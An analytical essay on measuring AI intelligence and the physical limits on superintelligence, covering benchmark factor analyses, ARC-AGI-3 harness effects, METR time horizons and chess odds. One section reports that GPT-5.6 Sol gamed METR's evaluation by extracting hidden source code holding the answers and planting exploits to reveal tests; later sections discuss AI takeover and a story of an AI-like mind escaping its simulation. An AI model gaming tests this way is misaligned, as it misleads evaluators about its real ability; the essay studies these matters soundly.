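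Zhu repeated the exercise on newer systems, using scores that the firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, where one model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results aren't independent.

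Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from 29 models in 2023, and Maimon and colleagues extracted eight from 60 models in 2026. Zhu points out that the count depends as much on the rule for when to stop extracting factors as on the data. It also depends on which tests the researchers include. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models on creative tasks and reports a creativity factor that remains after the researchers control for reasoning.

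Language models improve at everything at once because their developers use similar methods on similar text, and a bigger or later model usually gets more of whatever helps. When Kearns removed the effect of scale from a set of benchmark scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true fall could be zero. Similarly, a study that mixed six-year-olds with adults would find a very strong general factor, because age raises every score.

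Zhu also tested how much a single number misses by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting language models' scores on it from their other scores. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a three-factor profile accounted for 81 per cent. The profile's advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. A single number therefore ranks models on tests like these nearly as well as three numbers do.

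### Skill and the speed of learning it

A high score can come from practice. This is the main objection to measuring intelligence by skill in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can produce a system that is very skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly cope with a new one. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless it already knew a nearly identical game. Chollet therefore insists on controlling for prior knowledge and experience, and on considering how far the new task differs from the old ones.

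Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give speed of learning less weight. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of their chess, but if both had practised equally hard, most people would expect the quicker learner to do better at the next game. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that all of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The difference between skill and speed of learning matters for power because an agent facing a new opponent or a new kind of bear can't rely on having practised.

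Chollet's idea led to the ARC-AGI tests, now in their third generation. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a series of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to press buttons, work out the rules and the goal from the results, and then plan a way to win. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation set its standard for efficiency by having about 500 members of the public play and taking the median number of actions for each level among those who finished.

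### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and ways to act. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

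| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that the harnesses differed. OpenAI had already described a similar jump for Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress its history.

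Both scores are genuine. The Standard harness treats models from different companies alike, so it is better for ranking them, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a customer who buys Astra can use it with its memory features on. Each score therefore measures a model together with its equipment. A hiker's thinking is easy to separate from a motorcycle, but it is less clear whether a record of one's own earlier reasoning is part of the mind or a tool.

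In the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead here. But the count starts with the game, so it excludes what Astra learned in training and what the human players learned earlier in their lives. It also excludes money and energy. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. The organisation calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

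### Ten domains and no legs

One could also test a machine on the whole range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The model has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. They chose ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and adapted tests designed for people.

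| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These totals describe models from 2023 and 2025, so they shouldn't stand in for a system like Astra.

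Physical ability counts for almost nothing in the total because Hendrycks and colleagues want their test to cover the mind and not the "quality of its actuators or sensors". One common version of the theory lists sixteen broad human abilities, including touch, smell and bodily coordination. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. The nearest thing to a motor skill in their test is moving a virtual mouse quickly, which is worth one point in the speed domain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but includes a sensory and motor domain in its score for generality, so learning to run through a forest would raise a machine's score there but not on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

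The weights are harder to defend. A system could score 90 per cent overall with no ability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that it would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let fast processing make up for a missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that the total is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits multiplying the scores better than adding them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with taking the domains from a theory they can't revise to suit themselves, but points out that they still chose the weights and how to adapt human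 tests to machines.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a system completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a system finishes 90 per cent of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take four hours and a fifth of those that take twelve. Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours. The system may finish a four-hour task much faster than a person would, since the horizon doesn't measure how long the system can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

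In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three answers. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
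|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The top of the middle interval equals more than five years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day, so the highest estimate is far longer than any task METR set. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.

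Whether the cheating should count depends on what the measurement is for. If intelligence is defined as success at achieving goals, a program whose goal is a high score succeeds by stealing the answer. But METR wanted to know how hard a programming task the model could do, and stealing the answer doesn't show that. Someone worried about AI systems evading human controls might learn more from the cheating than from the time horizon.

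### What one point means

New models outgrow old benchmarks, so testers often have no single set of tasks on which to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models on one scale by combining 38 benchmarks, according to Zhu. A model needn't take every benchmark, as long as enough others link it to the rest. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit this curve:

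expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On a benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.1, going from 150 to 151 points raises the expected score from 50 to 52.5 per cent, but going from 170 to 171 raises it only from about 88 to 89 per cent. On a steeper benchmark with a = 0.2, the step from 150 to 151 adds 5 percentage points. One point on the index therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of test marks. A gap between two models on the index predicts how their scores will differ, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts results between two chess players.

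The curve depends only on the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions. Doubling them all and halving every a would not change them either. Epoch therefore had to set the scale by convention. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

### Does general intelligence exist?

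All these totals assume that it makes sense to measure general ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, denied this on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. He uses chess as his example and says of people, "We suck." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

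Both have to deal with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. A small example shows how it works. Each of four boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes 16 possible arrangements, and someone opens boxes until they find a coin. They find one in the first box in 8 arrangements, by the second box in 12, by the third in 14 and by the fourth in 15. These numbers are the same for every order of searching, however clever, because an empty box gives no information about the others when all arrangements count equally. A searcher can do better only if some arrangements are more likely than others, for example because coins tend to lie side by side, and the search method suits those arrangements.

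In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) conclude from the theorem that a truly general AI is not feasible. That is correct if "general" means good at every possible problem. But nearly all possible problems are patternless, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorem doesn't rule out a mind that is good at most real-world problems. They argue more convincingly that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads itself over many. Chess programs, for example, beat Magnus Carlsen. The strong correlations between language models' scores on different tests don't refute this, since the models that are better at everything are mostly newer and often bigger.

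Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialise to some extent, so the theorem does little damage to his position. His appeal to what a brain could learn with enough time and memory is weaker, because a response that takes 10,000 years to work out doesn't help a hiker facing a bear. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time or memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that a universal computer can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and that this could well make it less intelligent.

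Much of this disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, which is all that many writers mean by the term. LeCun and Hassabis also agree that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, as both said at Davos in January (Fortune, 2026).

Chen and colleagues took the opposite view in *Nature* the following month. They start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence we accept from people. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California lists their three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues credit the best language models with the first two levels,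 and few people reach the third.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also replying on Daily Nous, objects that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces them. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism of language models already explains their behaviour, and that a claim of general intelligence would need evidence of something the mechanism can't explain. That seems too strict. If neuroscientists explained everything a person did by the workings of neurons, few of us would conclude that the person had never been intelligent. Maudlin's point is better, but it matters more for whether a machine understands than for what it can do, since a look-up table of perfect moves would still beat a chess player.

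Daniel Story found an inconsistency that is more relevant to the bear analogy. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet they call it anthropocentric bias when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. If controlling a body counts, a text-only system fails that part of the test. If it doesn't, passing shows only that the system thinks as well as a person, and the system may still be unable to do what people do.

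Chen and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Cegłowski also used Hawking as an example, to argue that intelligence isn't enough to get a cat into a carrier. The two points are compatible because Chen and colleagues are describing how well Hawking thought, while Cegłowski is describing what he could do unaided.

### Twice as intelligent?

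GPT-5's total on the ten domains is 2.1 times GPT-4's, but the ratio is 1.6 if we count only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 3.1 if we count only the other seven. None of these is the true ratio of their intelligence, because there is no correct number of points for each domain to be worth. Similarly, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness is eight times Sol's, but that doesn't mean Astra is eight times as intelligent. The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero, so a ratio of two scores on it makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. Time horizons do allow ratios, since eight hours is twice four, but these ratios compare the lengths of programming tasks rather than intelligence.

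These scores do support a ranking. If Astra beats Sol in the same harness on one set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it will probably beat Sol on another set like it. Confidence should fall as the tasks become less similar. Zhu warns that both of the paper's statistical checks use data from only a single leaderboard, so they can't show whether a good score predicts good work in a real job. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their total score doesn't directly predict automation.

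These tests are even further from measuring power. ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent who can change the rules or switch the player off, and no test described here measures what a system owns, who trusts it or what it is connected to. A low total score would not show that a system was harmless, either. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run cyber campaigns against power grids. Either could do enormous damage even if it scored zero for long-term memory, music and moving a computer mouse.

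## Physical limits that more thinking does not remove

However well the hiker thinks, the bear still runs at 56 km/h. A superintelligence would run into limits of the same sort. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five kinds:

- The outside world works at its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and people take time to answer.
- Data may be missing, and without it extra intelligence may not help.
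- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People and their institutions stand in the way, through laws, habits and governments.
- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether, such as sending a message faster than light.

Amodei takes his approach from economics. More intelligence does little for a laboratory that is waiting for a cell culture, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He expects such limits to hold back even a very capable AI at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them over time, except for the laws of physics.

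### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, he argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people and will speed up science, but he expects very little to happen the day after such machines arrive.

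Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years spent thinking and six spent waiting for year-long experiments that must run one after another. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that existing hardware could in principle do human-style thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could do the work of a million firings a second. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, which they guess would not add much delay. At 10,000 times human speed, the four years of thinking would take three and a half hours, but the drug would still take six years because the experiments would run no faster.

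Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.4, the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however large s becomes.

This assumes that the project will always need six experiments, one after another. A better thinker might choose experiments that reveal more, as Amodei suggests, or run several at once. If two rounds were enough, the drug would take two years, a fivefold speed-up. Better thinking can therefore shorten the wait for experiments, even though faster thinking can't. Amodei believes that biology has a lot of delay that better thinking could remove. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

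*Contra EY*, a reply to an essay by Yudkowsky, argues from history that even a superintelligence would need decades to develop something wholly new. Moderna went from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to a first batch of vaccine in 45 days, but this followed 36 years of work on mRNA vaccines. The 36 years are poor evidence of a minimum development time, because some of them were lost to lack of support. Chip manufacturing, raised by a commenter quoted in the post, is a better example. Even with the specialised machinery in place, a factory takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The commenter accepts that a superintelligence might shorten this, but it would first have to design, build and install faster machines.

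Some waits are fixed. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, sending a message there and getting a reply takes about six minutes, because signals can't travel faster than light.

### Twenty more days of weather

Chaos is easier to put into numbers. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures today's state with an error δ, the error after t days is about δ × e^(λt), where λ is now the rate of growth. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

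T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times finer would divide δ by 1,000, which is about ten doublings, so the forecast would last 20 days longer. Measurements a million times finer would add 40 days. To gain a year, forecasters would need measurements about 10^55 times finer, and a metre divided by 10^55 is far smaller than a proton.

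Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that predicting a chaotic system in detail has a low ceiling, meaning that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent can't do it very well. They add that quantum uncertainty limits how small δ, the error in the initial measurement, can get. A superintelligence might be better than people at finding the system's long-run statistics, which are sometimes predictable. But it could know what July weather is usually like without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day.

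Real weather may be harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that such a system can follow exact laws and still look to any observer as if it did not. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (Lutsko, 2019) explains why with a model accurate down to 10 km. Improving it to 5 km extends the forecast a little, improving it to 2.5 km adds less, and so on. If the first improvement added an hour and each later one added half as much as the one before, infinitely many improvements would add only two hours.

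Researchers still dispute how far this applies to the atmosphere. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* makes the main objection, that Lorenz emphasised a flow with an unrealistic spread of energy across scales. Theory and observation favour a steeper spread for large weather systems. With that spread, the simplest theory has errors doubling at about the same rate at every scale, and the original formula applies again. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the largest scales, so the smallest eddies may often not be what limits a forecast.

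The longest weather forecasts so far were made with knowledge of the outcome, which a real forecaster doesn't have. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until it reproduced the weather that had followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set adjusted over 32 days, some skill lasted to day 33. Forecasts adjusted using only the first 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30. When they gave another model the same starting conditions, the error fell by only 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's faults.

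AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In physics-based models, the tiniest starting errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such rapid growth in AI weather models and traced its absence to training data that leaves out small, fast motions. Similar growth did appear in a version of the Pangu-Weather model that moves forward one hour at a time, and its forecasts stayed useful for two days, compared with nine for the 24-hour version.

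The same researchers also point out that not every claimed limit can be trusted. According to an earlier estimate, learning to forecast from past weather would take about 10^30 years of data. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years of it and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The limit on forecasting remains, but people had vastly overestimated the data needed to get near it.

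### Balancing a broom

An agent that can act on a system doesn't have to predict it far ahead to control it. Suppose someone balances a broom on one palm. It leans a millimetre off centre, and the error doubles every fifth of a second. Without correction, the broom is about a metre off after two seconds and has fallen. But if the hand brings the lean back to within a millimetre every fifth of a second, the error never exceeds two millimetres, and the broom stays up for as long as the corrections continue.

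Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post point out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. One adds that people cope with weather mostly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Another commenter replies that ordinary people already manipulate one another. A swindler, for instance, doesn't need to know what the victim will be thinking next month, because the swindler can adjust the story during the conversation.

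Control has limits too. A person can balance a broom only by keeping a hand under it, and nobody has that kind of continuous control over the weather. Another commenter observes that opponents who check and correct more often can undo a cleverer agent's interference, and that they can base their choices on random numbers the agent cannot guess.

### Too many possibilities

Some problems are hard because there are too many answers to try. If a planner faces n yes-or-no choices that all affect one another, there are 2^n possible plans. Each added choice doubles that number, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can search through only about ten more choices in the same time. Similarly, measurements a thousand times finer extend a forecast only by the time its error takes to double ten times. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* gives scheduling, optimal planning and simulation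 as practical problems that grow this way.

He points out that if P ≠ NP, this holds for every possible reasoner. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly with their size. NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check that quickly, even if finding them takes far longer. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would show only that no method is fast on every case, and many real cases are easier than the worst ones. A delivery firm can also settle for a route 2 per cent longer than the best.

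A better method can help much more than a faster computer. If one reduced the search from 2^n plans to 1.1^n, the planner could handle about seven times as many choices for the same effort. By Rice's theorem, which Raye also cites, no single method can answer a given non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program. He infers that intelligent machines can't, in general, predict one another's behaviour. But engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially those written to make such proofs easier.

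Cipher designers rely on this kind of hardness. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If the machine became a thousand times faster, adding ten bits to the key would cancel the gain. For most ciphers, though, nobody has ruled out a clever shortcut that avoids trying every key.

No amount of thinking can break a one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. If the encrypted message is six letters long, one key decrypts it to ATTACK and another to DEFEND, and every key is equally likely. An eavesdropper therefore learns only the message's length. A superintelligence might still find out what the message says by other means, such as bribing the clerk who holds the key or watching which way the tanks go.

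### What nobody has measured

Sometimes the evidence fits two explanations equally well. Suppose 80 per cent of patients who take a drug recover, against 40 per cent of those who don't. Perhaps the drug works, or perhaps it does nothing and healthier people are more likely to take it. More records of the same sort can't settle this. But if a doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, the first explanation predicts 80 and 40 per cent again. The second predicts the same recovery rate in both groups, which would be 60 per cent if half the original patients took the drug. Raye argues that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would sometimes have to leave and intervene. Similarly, Kelly thinks people a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

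Yudkowsky answers that people vastly underestimate how much can be learned from the data they already have. In his short story *That Alien Message*, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern. The flickering delivers about 4.2 million bits in a month and a half and then stops for ten years. Researchers eventually work out that the bits encode a picture of a world with different physics, and after a few more pictures they can guess many of its laws. The senders turn out to be slow, rather stupid aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. The humans, who are in the position of an AI, eventually break out.

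Outside the story, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that each extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one out of a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits. A webcam frame holds millions of bits. Most of them are redundant, but he is right that scientists rule out far fewer possibilities per bit than this limit allows.

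The apple example is less convincing because general relativity and Newton's theory differ by at most about one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Over a one-metre fall, that is less than a nanometre, which is too small for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence could still think of general relativity, which is all Yudkowsky claims, and he allows that it might favour Newton's theory. But to choose between the two, it would need other evidence, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the 1919 eclipse.

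The people in the story don't rely on thought alone, either. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments, then trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials that arrive in the post. They also live through half a billion years in three alien days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. That is six million times the speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares estimate for existing hardware.

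His more general point survives these objections. A bound can be far larger than people assume when they hear that something is bounded. A supernova's power is bounded, for example, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Raye agrees that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, although he says in a footnote that evidence increasingly shows the human brain converging on physical limits. A rough calculation suggests otherwise, at least for energy. A computer at body temperature must give off at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules for each bit it erases, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The brain has very roughly 10^14 connections. If each carried ten signals a second and every signal counted as 1,000 erased bits, the brain would still be several thousand times below the limit. Nobody knows how to build such a computer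 or how much better it would think.

### Pipes and politics

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds back economic growth. Growth requires people to make real objects, and the planet has only so much land, water and energy. An economy growing at 10 per cent a year becomes almost eleven times larger in 25 years. Designers also have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and Fukuyama says that no amount of superintelligence can simulate how materials behave. That is too strong as a general claim, because engineers already simulate a great deal before they build. Kelly makes the safer claim that somebody still has to test the simulation.

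Fukuyama's best example is a city without clean water. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide it. People already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some places, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

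Fukuyama is right that another engineering plan wouldn't help. But these obstacles are people, who sometimes change their minds or lose their jobs. A reader replying to him points out that protests can force governments to act and that the prospect of profit can speed things up. A clever adviser might also find a deal that compensates the workers and phases in the charges. Carrying it out would still take money and authority, and the adviser might have neither.

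### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply the argument about chaos to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields. But the further ahead anyone plans, the more the result depends on unpredictable events and people. Far enough ahead, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They say the relevant contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and humans assisted by short-term AI systems, and they don't expect the AI to have an overwhelming advantage.

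Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. They cite Swedish army test scores for men who later rose to prominent positions. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85 above, and members of parliament 0.7 above, though the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

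The scores show who got these jobs, not what a cleverer person would do in them. Medical schools, unlike voters, select for high marks. But the table also contains some evidence that points the other way, because chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Those running companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 above average, and those running companies with 25 to 249 scored 0.6. All these men also lie within a narrow human range, so their scores are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

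In 2022, the best AI systems could complete programming tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol reached tasks of about 11 hours this June. This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, because they count writing software to a specification as a short-term goal, however long it takes. By "long-term" they mean plans on the scale of taking over the world, which METR's tasks don't test. Such plans involve large numbers of people, and nobody can properly judge them until they have been carried out.

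The growth does count against one of their supporting arguments. They say that long tasks are hard to learn because, if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, an agent gets through 69 steps half the time. But if the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, it gets through 693. Making an agent ten times more reliable lets it complete tasks ten times as long, whereas measuring the weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only a few days. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can complete even longer tasks.

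The same applies to some strategies. A chief executive who revises the plan every week has less need to predict the next ten years, and an advantage in each week's decisions could add up. Barak and Edelman would answer that a human executive with good AI advisers could do the same. They may be right, but whether the human could keep up is a separate question from whether the future is predictable. One of their readers also objects that an AI would need to find only one winning strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists.

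### The bear's speed and the bear

Thinking can't change the speed of light, any more than it can change the speed of a bear. Nor can it change the minimum heat of computation, the secrecy of a one-time pad or the rate at which errors grow in a chaotic system that nobody can intervene in. Slow experiments and missing data are usually obstacles that an agent may be able to get around by choosing a better experiment or building a new instrument, just as a hiker who can't outrun a bear may be able to avoid it. The same is true of most political obstacles, though getting around them may take money or force as well as thought.

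Whether a limit can be got round often depends on the goal. Thinking harder won't tell a farmer whether it will rain on 7 July next year, but a farmer who only needs the crop to survive can dig a reservoir. The deadline matters too. A physicist who lacks data can build a collider to get it in twenty years, but not in a week. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round most limits over time, but whether it does depends on how much time it has and whether anyone is trying to stop it.

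## How much material a stronger mind can give away: chess odds

Chess is one of the few activities in which we can measure both an advantage in thinking, using the players' ratings, and an advantage in resources, by counting the pieces. A strong player who meets a weak one may agree to start with a piece missing, which is called giving odds. A player who gives queen odds, for example, starts without a queen. The handicap that makes the two players' games come out even shows how much material the gap in skill is worth.

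Most chess ratings use the Elo scale. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the formula predicts

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where E is the player's average score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Players with equal ratings have D = 0, so each should average 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which means ten points for every one that the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

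The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applies this to himself. He estimates his own rating at about 1,100 and gives 3,549 for Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any person. For him D is −2,449, so

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

The formula is crude for gaps this large. titotal suspects his real chance is even lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

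### An extra queen

titotal then took pieces off Stockfish's side of the board and played against it at full strength.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 |

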